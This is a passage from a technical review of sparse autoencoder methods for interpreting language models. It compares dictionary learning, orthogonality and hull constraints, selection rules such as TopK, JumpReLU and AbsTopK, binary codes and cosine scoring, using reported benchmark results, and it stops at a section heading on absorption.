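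The paper concludes that the dictionary, not the encoder, is the bottleneck, but its appendices do not consistently support this. One reports that the FISTA versions "consistently improve over raw SAEs", especially on new combinations, and another describes the amortised encoder as the bottleneck. The strength of FISTA's sparsity penalty also matters. At a better setting than the one in the main test, MCC with 5,000 concepts rose from about 0.25 to 0.4 for the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. The abstract in the conference proceedings describes a range of hybrids that gradually undo amortisation and "recover" performance on new combinations. Overall, replacing the encoder with FISTA often helped a little, but the results remained far below the oracle's.

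TopK is an exception that supports the opposing view. With 100 concepts, its atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA using those atoms started at an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. Yet only 49 per cent of the latents its encoder activated were correct, and in the data experiment the complete autoencoder scored no more than about 0.45. The comparison is rough because these numbers come from separate experiments, but they suggest a good dictionary with a poor encoder. It is unclear whether this also holds with more concepts. According to the text, TopK's advantage disappears at 5,000, but according to a figure caption, its atoms keep a similarity above 0.9 at every size.

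Even when the dictionary is clearly at fault, the test cannot show why. Classical dictionary learning and a sparse autoencoder both have a linear decoder, but they differ in how they compute codes during training and in whether they update the codes and atoms in turn or together. If classical learning finds better atoms from the same data, its better codes are an obvious possible reason. O'Neill and colleagues gave this explanation when a solver barely improved their own trained autoencoders, and David Klindt is an author of both papers. The dictionary also depends on the encoder in Nelson and colleagues' theory, which guarantees a unique dictionary only if the encoder can produce sparse, accurate codes for it.

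The learned dictionaries were still useful as starting points. With 100 concepts, classical learning that began from TopK's atoms reached an MCC of 0.94 in 5 rounds of updates, while a random start took about 50. Training an autoencoder and then refining its atoms with better codes would keep most of the speed of one-pass training. With 5,000 concepts or more, though, the advantage over a random start disappeared.

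### Small margins on language models

Nobody knows the true dictionary for a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well classifiers could sort texts using each method's codes. The eight datasets covered topics such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. The dictionaries had 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, mean accuracy | Gemma-2-2B, mean accuracy |
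|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Classical dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |

Classical dictionary learning beat the autoencoder on all eight Gemma datasets, by between 0.31 and 2.24 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six of them, but the average lead was only 0.17 points. The lead on Pythia was also 0.17 points, which is fewer than two extra correct answers per test set of 1,000 examples. Autoencoder codes beat raw activations by 0.07 points on the Gemma news dataset, although the paper says they never did better.

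The Pythia dictionaries were trained on 50,000 tokens, while autoencoders meant for practical use are commonly trained on hundreds of millions. The classifiers could also combine all the latents, so a high score shows that the code kept the relevant information, but not that any single latent matches a concept. The experiments do show that per-sample inference is practical with 16,384 latents. But the datasets do not withhold known combinations of concepts, so the main claim about new combinations remains untested on language models.

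### Why refinement helped in one study and barely in the other

In Sun and colleagues' version of this test, refinement reduced absorption, splitting and dead latents. The two groups probably reached different conclusions mainly because they measured different things. A solver with bad atoms can still find the best combination of them, which lowers the reconstruction error and can change which latents are active. But it cannot change the atoms' directions to match the true concepts, and MCC depends directly on that match.

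The results of Sun and colleagues and Vafaii and colleagues are more alike when the outcomes they measure are more alike. Vafaii and colleagues' closest outcome to the MCC in Sun and colleagues' experiments is how well latents detect labelled concepts. They found little gain for BatchTopK on this outcome, although latents on Pythia-160M did become more selective.

The artificial data also differ from text in having no hierarchy of concepts, which occur in nearly random combinations. Absorption involves confusion between general and specific concepts, which are common in text but missing here, so the experiment cannot confirm or refute the drop in absorption on Gemma.

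Baselines partly explain why the two studies found improvements of different sizes. The large improvement in reconstruction on Pythia started from the faulty TopK baseline. In the artificial tests, an unsuitable penalty setting hid some of the benefit of FISTA. With sound baselines and a well-chosen penalty, both studies would probably show that refinement gives modestly better codes from the same imperfect atoms.

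### When the training objective prefers the wrong atoms

Better codes during training would not guarantee the right dictionary either, because the objective can favour other atoms. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves this for features that occupy several dimensions. Suppose a feature's activations have length one and point in every direction of a plane. Two perpendicular atoms span the plane, but an activation halfway between them needs a value of 0.71 on each, for a total penalty of 1.41. With an extra atom in that direction, the activation needs only one latent with a value of 1, which reduces the penalty to 1. If the dictionary has spare atoms, spreading them around the plane therefore lowers the penalty, even when a solver finds the best code for every activation.

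The same pressure can merge features, such as "red" and "square", into a single latent for "red square". Researchers call this feature composition. As with absorption, the merged atom overlaps with the atoms for its parts. Several groups have therefore tried to improve dictionaries by penalising such overlaps.

### Pushing atoms apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty based on each atom's closest neighbour. At every training step they divide the $m$ atoms at random into $K$ groups. The penalty is

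$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\,j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2,$$

where $C_k$ is the $k$-th group. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular and "red square" lies halfway between them, each of the three has a closest neighbour with a cosine of 0.71, so the average penalty is 0.5. Without the merged atom it would be zero.

Comparing every pair among 65,536 atoms would take about 4.3 billion comparisons per step. Comparing atoms only within groups of 8,192 cuts this to an eighth, and because the groups change every step, any given pair still shares a group about once every eight steps. Korznikov and colleagues also found that applying the penalty only every fifth step, at five times the strength, gave nearly the same results.

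They added the penalty to BatchTopK autoencoders and compared them with plain BatchTopK and with Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general features first. The table gives their results for autoencoders with 70 active latents at layer 20 of two language models. To measure composition, they trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the atoms and recorded how much of the atoms' variance it explained. Lower is better for composition and absorption, and higher is better for the other columns.

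| Model and autoencoder | Explained variance | Composition | Absorption | Removing a false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
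| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE more than halved absorption and lowered explained variance by less than 0.01. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced absorption much further and were better at removing false cues, but they reconstructed less accurately. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that they also take about 50 per cent more compute to train than ordinary autoencoders. In the group's main tests, on layer 12 of Gemma, all three had about the same automated interpretability scores and probing accuracy, so OrtSAE's penalty did not make latents noticeably easier to explain.

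The reduction in absorption is the most convincing of these gains, because absorption depends on when latents are active. The composition measure is weaker evidence because it is closer to what the penalty optimises. Random directions would also do well on it, since they are hard to rebuild from a smaller set, and OrtSAE's atoms ended up nearly as far apart as randomly initialised ones. Good reconstruction does not show that the atoms are meaningful either, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports strong reconstruction from decoders held close to their random starting directions.

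A more basic worry is that some true features may overlap. If a language model represents "cat" and "dog" with similar directions, a penalty on similarity between atoms moves at least one atom away from the correct direction. Costa and colleagues' conditionally orthogonal dictionaries allow this overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes the sum of squared inner products over all pairs of atoms, which also discourages atoms from pointing in opposite directions.

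*MetaSAEs* (2026) instead penalises an atom if a sparse combination of other directions can rebuild it. In principle, this penalises "red square" but not "cat" or "dog", as long as neither can be built from a few simpler parts. *C²R* (2026), which encourages consistency across samples, reports atoms slightly less similar to each other than OrtSAE's and lower absorption, including on an 8-billion-parameter model. Orthogonality may therefore be more a result of good features than a way to get them, but the tests so far cannot settle this.

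### Keeping atoms close to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, constrain the atoms in a different way. Each atom must be a weighted average of real activations:

$$d_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,c_i,\qquad w_{ji}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_{ji}=1.$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the points $c_i$. Using every activation would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues group the data into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. Training adjusts the weights $w_{ji}$. A relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance outside the hull. The aim is to keep atoms from pointing in directions the model never uses, and to make separate training runs produce similar dictionaries.

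All the experiments in *Archetypal SAE* use vision models. On DINOv2, the relaxed version explained 89.3 per cent of the variance, against 89.5 per cent for TopK. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs rose from 0.54 to 0.93. But the atoms within one dictionary also became more alike. Coherence, a measure of this similarity, rose from 0.73 to 0.97, whereas OrtSAE is designed to reduce similarity between atoms.

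Two further tests suggest that the atoms were more meaningful than TopK's. On a ViT image classifier with 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between each class's direction in the final layer and its closest atom was 0.50 for the best relaxed version and 0.29 for TopK. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. The hull-constrained autoencoders were correct about 95 per cent of the time and TopK about 82 per cent. The four objects came from a set of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would have scored between 56 and 80 per cent, which makes TopK's 82 per cent a weaker result than it looks.

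The improvement in agreement between runs has a simpler explanation. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every constrained run began with the same cluster centres as its atoms, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. They gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same starting atoms and compared the results on Pythia-160M:

| Autoencoder | Distance between two runs | Explained variance |
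|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Hull constraint, cluster-centre start | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, cluster-centre start | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone made runs agree more closely than the constraint did, and it worsened reconstruction much less. When both kinds of autoencoder started from random atoms, the constrained runs converged on each other about half as fast as the unconstrained ones. This test used one layer of one small language model, with untuned settings. It is not evidence against the gains on the other two benchmarks, although the cluster-centre start could have contributed to those gains too.

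The constraint may have a more fundamental problem in language models, because features rarely occur alone. Suppose "cat" always appears with "animal", at equal strength. Any average of activations that contains some "cat" then contains at least as much "animal", so no atom inside the hull can isolate what is specific to cats. The relaxed version can move an atom towards the cat-specific direction, but only by the allowed distance.

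## Rules for choosing which features are active

Most commonly used sparse autoencoders have the same encoder, a single matrix multiplication, and differ in the rule that turns its scores into a sparse code. If this rule limits quality, researchers can improve an autoencoder by changing it, which adds almost no computation per token and requires no extra layers or iterations. The evidence clearly supports replacing the original rule, a ReLU trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of the latent values. The differences among its successors are small, and studies often disagree about which is better.

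### Wrong latents and wrong values

An encoder can activate the wrong latents, or it can give the right latents the wrong values. The squared error splits exactly into a part for each mistake. Let $x_S$ be the closest point to the activation $x$ that the active atoms can reach with any values. The difference $x-x_S$ is perpendicular to every active atom, so by Pythagoras' theorem

$$\|x-Dz\|_2^2=\|x-x_S\|_2^2+\|x_S-Dz\|_2^2.$$

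Only a different support can reduce $\|x-x_S\|_2^2$. Better magnitudes can bring the remainder down to zero.

In the five-atom example, TopK selected $e_1$ and $d_5$ for an activation made of $e_1$ and $e_2$. The squared error was 0.84, and refitting the magnitudes reduced it to 0.43, so the wrong choice of atoms and the wrong magnitudes each accounted for about half. Selecting $e_1$ and $e_2$ would have given zero error, because their scores of 1.2 and 0.8 were already the right magnitudes.

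A selection rule can use only the scores it receives, here 1.2, 0.8, 0, 0 and 1.0. No single threshold keeps latent 2 and drops latent 5. Separate thresholds of 0.6 for latents 1 to 4 and 1.1 for latent 5 give exactly the right code. But when feature 5 is present alone at strength 1, latent 5 also scores 1.0, the other four score 0.5, and no latent activates. Separate thresholds therefore replace one mistake with another, which helps if the new mistake is rarer in the data. An encoder with more steps can avoid this trade-off by changing the scores.

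### How an L1 penalty shrinks magnitudes

Consider one active latent whose atom has length one and overlaps with no other active atom. If its correct value is $a$, training with an L1 penalty favours the $z$ that minimises

$$(a-z)^2+\lambda z.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $z=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a correct value of 2 becomes 1.8, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and anything below 0.2 becomes zero. Shrinking 2 to 1.8 adds 0.04 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.08. This lowers the objective without increasing sparsity, because the same latent is still active.

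When several active atoms overlap, the values fall by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

where $D_S$ contains only the active atoms and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. For two atoms with inner product $c$, each value falls by $\lambda/(2(1+c))$. In the three-atom example $c$ was 0.6, which gives 0.125, the shortfall that ISTA left.

Multiplying every latent by a constant does not fix this, because 1.8 needs a factor of 1.11 and 0.3 needs 1.67. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues add that the penalty can lead training to worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling afterwards cannot correct. They measured the bias in the length of the reconstructions, where 1 means no bias. Ordinary autoencoders scored below 1 on both a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B, and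 their scores fell further as the penalty grew.

### Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

The gated autoencoder computes the support and the magnitudes separately:

$$z=\mathbf{1}\big[W_g(x-b)+c_g>0\big]\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x-b)+c_m\big).$$

The bracket produces a sparse mask of zeros and ones, the ReLU produces magnitudes, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. Each row of $W_m$ is the matching row of $W_g$ times a learned positive factor, which avoids doubling the size of the encoder. The design has only two more parameters per latent than an ordinary autoencoder.

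Training is harder, because the mask jumps from 0 to 1 and has a slope of zero everywhere else. Gradients therefore cannot pass through it to the gate's weights. The loss has three terms to get round this:

1. the squared error of the reconstruction from $z$;
2. an L1 penalty on the positive gate scores;
3. the squared error of a second reconstruction, which uses the positive gate scores as the code and a frozen copy of the decoder.

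The second reconstruction trains the gate to detect useful features, and freezing the copy prevents the shrunken gate scores from distorting the atoms. The penalty never acts directly on the magnitudes. The second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by 50 per cent but adds none at inference.

With shared rows, the mask and the magnitude depend on the same inner product, so the design reduces to a single encoder with a threshold:

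$$z_i=\begin{cases}u_i & \text{if } u_i>\theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $u_i$ is the latent's score. This function is JumpReLU. With a threshold of 0.8, a score of 1.2 gives a latent value of 1.2, whereas a ReLU with an offset of −0.8 would give 0.4.

A JumpReLU autoencoder learns the thresholds $\theta_i$ directly and replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) note in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* that because the threshold is a step, training must use a smooth surrogate to compute gradients. If the surrogate has a slope only near the threshold, only activations that score close to the threshold can change it. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly switches off the latent on activations that scored just above it. For each of these activations, the penalty falls by $\lambda$, but the squared error rises by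 about $\theta_i^2$ if the latent's atom overlaps with no others, so the two effects balance at $\theta_i=\sqrt\lambda$. At inference, each latent is active only if its score exceeds its own threshold, so the number of active latents varies from token to token.

### Fixed budgets

TopK removes both the penalty and the thresholds. It keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token, sets the others to zero, and trains on the squared error alone, apart from any extra term for dead latents. A researcher can therefore choose L0 directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU to the surviving scores, but these are almost always positive, and training curves with and without the ReLU were indistinguishable. But the gradient reaches only the selected latents, so a latent that never ranks among the top $k$ does not improve.

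Removing weak activations seems to make latents easier to describe. Gao and colleagues explained latents with short token patterns and tested how well the patterns predicted when a latent was active. At a similar L0, the patterns matched more than 1.5 times as large a share of the activations for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly more false positives.

TopK keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each token, regardless of how many it needs. BatchTopK keeps the $kN$ highest scores across a batch of $N$ tokens, so the number kept can vary between tokens (Naihin and Stambler, 2026, *Size Doesn't Matter*). Suppose $k=2$ and a batch contains two tokens, one with scores of 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 0.4, and the other with 1.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps two scores from each token, including the 0.3, while BatchTopK keeps three from the first and only the 1.5 from the second.

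A token's code should not depend on the other texts in its batch, so a fixed threshold usually replaces the shared budget after training. The same conversion works for TopK. The SAEBench releases of TopK autoencoders include a threshold equal to the average $k$-th highest score. Yin and colleagues explain that, with this threshold, the autoencoder can run as a JumpReLU-style gate at the same average L0. The rules therefore differ more in training than in what the finished encoder computes.

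### Several rules from one proximal step

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from a single formula. For a penalty $R$, the proximal operator takes a list of scores $u$ and returns

$$\arg\min_v\;\tfrac12\|v-u\|_2^2+\lambda R(v),$$

the code that stays close to the scores while keeping the penalty low. ISTA's threshold is this operator for the L1 penalty. Stopping after one step gives a one-pass encoder, as before, and its selection rule depends only on $R$:

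| Penalty | Negative values allowed? | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the latent values | No | ReLU after subtracting $\lambda$ |
| Number of active latents | No | JumpReLU with threshold $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ |
| None up to $k$ active latents, infinite beyond | No | TopK |
| None up to $k$ active latents, infinite beyond | Yes | AbsTopK |

The JumpReLU entry follows because dropping a score of $u$ adds $u^2/2$ to the objective, while keeping it adds $\lambda$. The operator therefore keeps scores above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ without changing their values. The factor of two, absent from the earlier $\sqrt\lambda$, comes from halving the squared error. BatchTopK fits the same scheme if the limit of $kN$ active features applies to the codes of a whole batch.

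Zhu and colleagues present this as a principled explanation for the better results of JumpReLU and TopK. It explains why those rules avoid shrinkage, since a fixed penalty per active latent does not depend on the latent's size. It gives less reason to think that they choose the right latents, because the operator treats the scores as if the atoms did not overlap. Overlap would be corrected only in later steps, which all these encoders leave out.

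Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. From scores of 1.2, −1.5 and 0.8 with $k=2$, TopK keeps 1.2 and 0.8, while AbsTopK keeps 1.2 and −1.5. They keep negative scores because, in their view, many concepts come in opposed pairs. One of their latents is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. A non-negative autoencoder would need two atoms pointing in opposite directions to represent this contrast.

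Replacing a pair of latents that have opposite directions with one signed latent saves room in the dictionary but does not make the code sparser, because a token uses only one latent of the pair anyway. At equal width, AbsTopK can represent up to twice as many directions as TopK, so part of any advantage may come from this extra capacity. Opposite directions also need not have opposite meanings. Two unrelated features that rarely occur together can share an axis in superposition, and a signed latent for that axis would need two separate explanations.

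### Comparisons between the rules

Comparisons from 2024 established that the L1-penalised ReLU was the weakest option. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. On Gemma-7B, they gave the gated dictionaries about 131,000 latents and the ordinary ones 50 per cent more, to equalise training compute. The gated dictionaries still reconstructed better at every L0, and typically needed half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction.

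Human raters saw a much smaller difference. They scored 342 latents from Pythia and Gemma 0, 1 or 2 for interpretability, without knowing which design each came from. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Halving the number of active latents had at most a slight effect on how interpretable each one was.

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and gated autoencoders. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU and ProLU at the same L0 and about as well as the gated design. Its lead over ReLU at an L0 of 128 grew as the dictionary got wider. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 Small, TopK's reconstructions also raised the language model's loss less than any other rule's did at the same L0.

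In 2025, Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most sparsity levels and did best on their probing and steering tasks. In one steering task, they used latents at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B to make the model safer on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The safety score rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK, 75.0 with JumpReLU and 75.2 with TopK.

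In the reconstruction tests, Zhu and colleagues varied JumpReLU's sparsity by setting its threshold by hand. Learned thresholds are the main point of JumpReLU's design, so these results are weak evidence about its usual form. A much simpler method, which uses labelled examples to find one steering direction, achieved a higher safety score than AbsTopK in three of the four combinations of model and layer.

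Nelson and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage of AbsTopK over TopK. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 40, AbsTopK had a higher squared error than TopK (0.177 against 0.166). It was also worse at removing a misleading cue (0.330 against 0.381) and at impairing one classifier without affecting others (0.031 against 0.043). They suggest that the training procedures differed. Neither study settles which rule is better, because the results are so sensitive to training.

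### The rule against the depth of the encoder

In Nelson and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-160M, adding steps to the encoder, for a total of five, improved reconstruction, whereas changing the selection rule to AbsTopK made it slightly worse.

The result was the reverse for agreement between training runs. Nelson and colleagues matched the latents of two runs, then divided the number active in both by the number active in either. This overlap rose from 0.398 with TopK to 0.631 with AbsTopK, but fell from 0.526 to 0.375 with the five-step encoder. Neither change made a real difference to how well a few latents identified labelled concepts.

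On the simplest synthetic data, AbsTopK lowered the error from 0.447 to 0.318. The true codes there were often negative, which a TopK latent cannot represent, so the data favoured AbsTopK by design. The extra steps still reduced the error more, removing almost all that remained. The claim that the rule matters more than depth therefore does not hold for reconstruction on clean data. It has better support on real activations, where extra steps improved reconstruction modestly and did not improve concept identification.

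### Learning the activation function

Yin and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much the rule itself contributes. Their rational autoencoder keeps the one-pass encoder but learns the function that converts scores into latent values:

$$z_i=C_{\text{out}}\max\!\left(0,\;r\!\left(\frac{u_i}{C_{\text{in}}}\right)\right),\qquad r(t)=\frac{a_0+a_1t+\dots+a_9t^9}{1+|b_1||t|+\dots+|b_8||t|^8}.$$

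The denominator is always at least 1, so the function is finite for every input. All latents share 18 coefficients and two scales. A latent is active when the numerator is positive, with no separate threshold.

The method starts by copying the weights of a trained autoencoder. For a ReLU autoencoder, the initial function is $r(t)=t$, which reproduces the original autoencoder exactly. For JumpReLU and TopK, the initial function is a steep curve that approximates the jump. Training then adjusts all the weights and the coefficients while holding L0 at its original value.

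Further training could improve an autoencoder even with its old activation function, so Yin and colleagues ran a control that froze the function and trained everything else. The table shows squared errors, multiplied by 100, for SAEBench autoencoders with 4,096 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

| Starting rule | L0 | Original error | After training, function frozen | After training, function learned |
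|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Learning the function accounts for 93 per cent of the improvement over the ReLU autoencoder. The rows exaggerate the gap between ReLU and the others because their L0 values differ. But at matched L0 values of about 40 and 80, the learned function closed around 80 per cent of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so most of ReLU's disadvantage disappears without a deeper encoder.

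During training, the function began as a straight line and developed a smooth jump at the origin, much like JumpReLU's built-in jump. The improvement therefore probably comes largely from undoing shrinkage, so it is weaker evidence that a better rule finds a better set of active features.

Across 51 autoencoders on Pythia-160M, with widths from 4,096 to 65,536, the rational version had a lower error in 47 cases, the same error in three and a higher error in one. The gains on JumpReLU and TopK, which already have a jump, were usually only a few per cent. Yin and colleagues prove that the best rational autoencoder is never worse than the best ReLU one, which follows because ReLU is a special case. Their proofs for JumpReLU and TopK need assumptions about the errors those rules leave. Their only check of interpretability found that classifiers using all the latents scored 93.71 per cent with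 the rational version and 93.69 per cent with the original. A training run takes under half an hour on one consumer GPU, so the method is a quick way to improve existing ReLU autoencoders.

### Binary codes

If magnitudes cause so much trouble, an autoencoder could do without them. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, set every latent that TopK selects to 1:

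$$\hat x = D\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(Wx+c)\big]+b.$$

Binary latents, which can only be 0 or 1, address a concern that latents often make sense only when strongly active. For example, one ordinary latent responded to documentation inside Python code at high values but to unrelated text at low ones. A binary latent has no weak activations that could carry such unrelated information. Since the conversion to 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, training uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead.

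Most of the tests used skip-transcoders, which have the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but predict the output of an MLP layer from its input and add a direct linear connection between the two. On SmolLM2-135M, a language model released by Hugging Face, binary latents scored at least as high on interpretability as continuous latents at every layer and every $k$ tested, but they increased the language model's loss more.

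The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it was active. An unweighted average counts every latent equally, however often it is active. Suppose 99 latents are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, and one is active on 50 per cent and scores 0.3. The plain average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.40, because most activations come from the poorly understood latent. The binary transcoders had latents of this kind, including one that had no recognisable meaning and was active on more than half of all tokens. No continuous latent was active on more than 10 per cent.

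Quirke and colleagues conclude that the uninterpretable information had moved from weak activations into very frequent latents. They suspect that some of this mixing is unavoidable, and they don't recommend binary codes for most purposes. In a larger run on SmolLM2-1.7B with $k=32$, however, the binary version kept its advantage after weighting, scoring 0.801 against 0.658 when a language model judged highlighted tokens and 0.702 against 0.670 when it judged whole passages. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the problem depends on the model or the training and is not inherent in binary codes.

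Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent frequent latents through the training objective. They set a latent to 1 whenever its score is at least zero, with no fixed budget. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of a batch, the objective adds a small multiple of

$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

together with a penalty on latents that vary together. The sum measures how unpredictable the latents are. A latent that is always on costs nothing, just like one that is always off, so Cho and colleagues judge a latent's activity by how far it departs from its own average.

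Cho and colleagues trained on four layers of Llama 3.2-1B and one of Llama 3.2-3B. In four of the five cases, the binary autoencoder had the most latents in active use (5,464 against 3,417 for TopK at layer 11 of the smaller model). But its average interpretability score was lower than TopK's in all five (0.360 against 0.440 at that same layer). They argue that their method also captures complex features that a language model struggles to describe. The scores are equally consistent with many of the additional latents having no clear meaning.

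### Scoring by direction

Every rule so far selects features by their inner products with the activation, which grow with the activation's length. Naihin and Stambler argue that the inner product is the wrong score to use. Many current language models apply RMSNorm before each attention or MLP block, which rescales the activation to a standard length, so the block's output depends almost entirely on the activation's direction. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of two tokens' activations, the model's predictions changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

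An encoder on the unnormalised activation still responds to length. A latent with a poor alignment of 0.3 scores 3.0 on an activation of length 10, beating a latent with an alignment of 0.9 on an activation of length 1. Under BatchTopK, long activations can therefore take a disproportionate share of the budget. Naihin and Stambler replace the inner product with

$$s_i=e^{\beta}\,\|x-b\|^{\alpha}\cos(x-b,\,w_i)+c_i.$$

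With $\alpha=1$ this is an ordinary inner product up to scale, and with $\alpha=0$ it depends only on direction. $\alpha$ is a learned parameter, either shared by all latents or separate for each.

On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80, the cosine score explained about as much variance as ordinary BatchTopK (0.771 against 0.770). But the accuracy of the single best latent at identifying a labelled concept rose from 0.667 to 0.813, averaged over three training runs. This gain is far larger than any difference between the newer selection rules. The cosine score did not make the average latent easier to describe, since a language model judged 19.2 per cent of cosine latents interpretable and 20.1 per cent of ordinary ones.

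The improvement also appeared with other selection rules, at 5 to 7 percentage points for TopK and 12 to 14 for AbsTopK. Competition between long and short activations cannot explain these gains, because TopK and AbsTopK choose among the latents of one token, and multiplying all of a token's scores by the same length does not change their order. The gains might come from other parts of the change, such as fixing the length of the encoder's rows or altering the balance between the scores and their offsets.

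Naihin and Stambler's account of what went wrong in the ordinary dictionary also needs checking. Of its latents, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86 per cent of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest input vectors. They report that the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions of those vectors were 9.5 times as long as the vectors themselves. Errors of that size would normally make the average squared error over all tokens at least 18 times the average squared length of the inputs, which is hard to reconcile with an explained variance of 0.770. They attribute the discrepancy to how each figure is normalised, but that does not seem enough to explain it.

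The learned values of $\alpha$ were about 0.26 when shared and 0.08 on average when separate, with none above 0.5. Naihin and Stambler take this to confirm that length is of little use, but $\alpha$ started at zero in training, so the low final values are weaker evidence than they seem. The benefit also depends on the model. It was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation. Ordinary scoring was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment on Qwen3-8B, where length may carry relevant information.

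### Readout scaling

The coordinates in which an autoencoder receives its input also affect its scores. Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied this effect in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, always using TopK as the selection rule. A language model's readout is the final matrix that turns an activation into logits, one number for each possible next token, and it stretches some directions much more than others. If it stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error in the second. An autoencoder trained on logits therefore concentrates on the first direction.

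Xiao and Wilson removed the stretching without losing any information. On synthetic data with a stretch ratio of 100, this raised the average cosine similarity between learned and true features from 0.506 to 0.913. When they instead generated the features in the stretched coordinates, removing the stretching lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. The best coordinates are those in which the features are sparse, but nobody knows in advance which those are for a language model.

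In two experiments, most of the benefit depended on the scores the encoder computed, so changing the loss alone was not enough. In the first, a related synthetic test, ordinary training on the stretched inputs scored 0.484. Correcting the weights of the errors raised this to 0.628, and also correcting the encoder's input raised it to 0.818. In the second, Naihin and Stambler found that equalising the gradients of long and short activations closed less than 7 per cent of the gap between inner-product and cosine scoring.

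The practical effect on language models was small. Xiao and Wilson trained autoencoders with 1,024 latents, 8 or 32 of them active, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-360M. Compared with training on logits, removing the scaling improved reconstruction of the unscaled activations in all 18 settings but worsened reconstruction of the logits in 17. Ordinary autoencoders trained on the activations did almost as well, because for these models the unscaled coordinates are only a rotation of the activations. In one typical case, the ordinary autoencoders explained 0.6392 of the variance, against 0.6397 for those trained without the scaling. In all 18 settings, the best single coordinate of the raw input identified the labelled categories more accurately than the best trained latent, so the better reconstruction did not produce better concept detectors.

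## How the sparsity setting changes the learned features

The training objective can favour the wrong atoms even when the codes are the best possible, as it did for features that fill a plane. The strength of this bias depends partly on how many latents the autoencoder can activate. This setting therefore changes the dictionary as well as the codes, and neither a stronger encoder nor a lower reconstruction error corrects the bias.

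### Absorption

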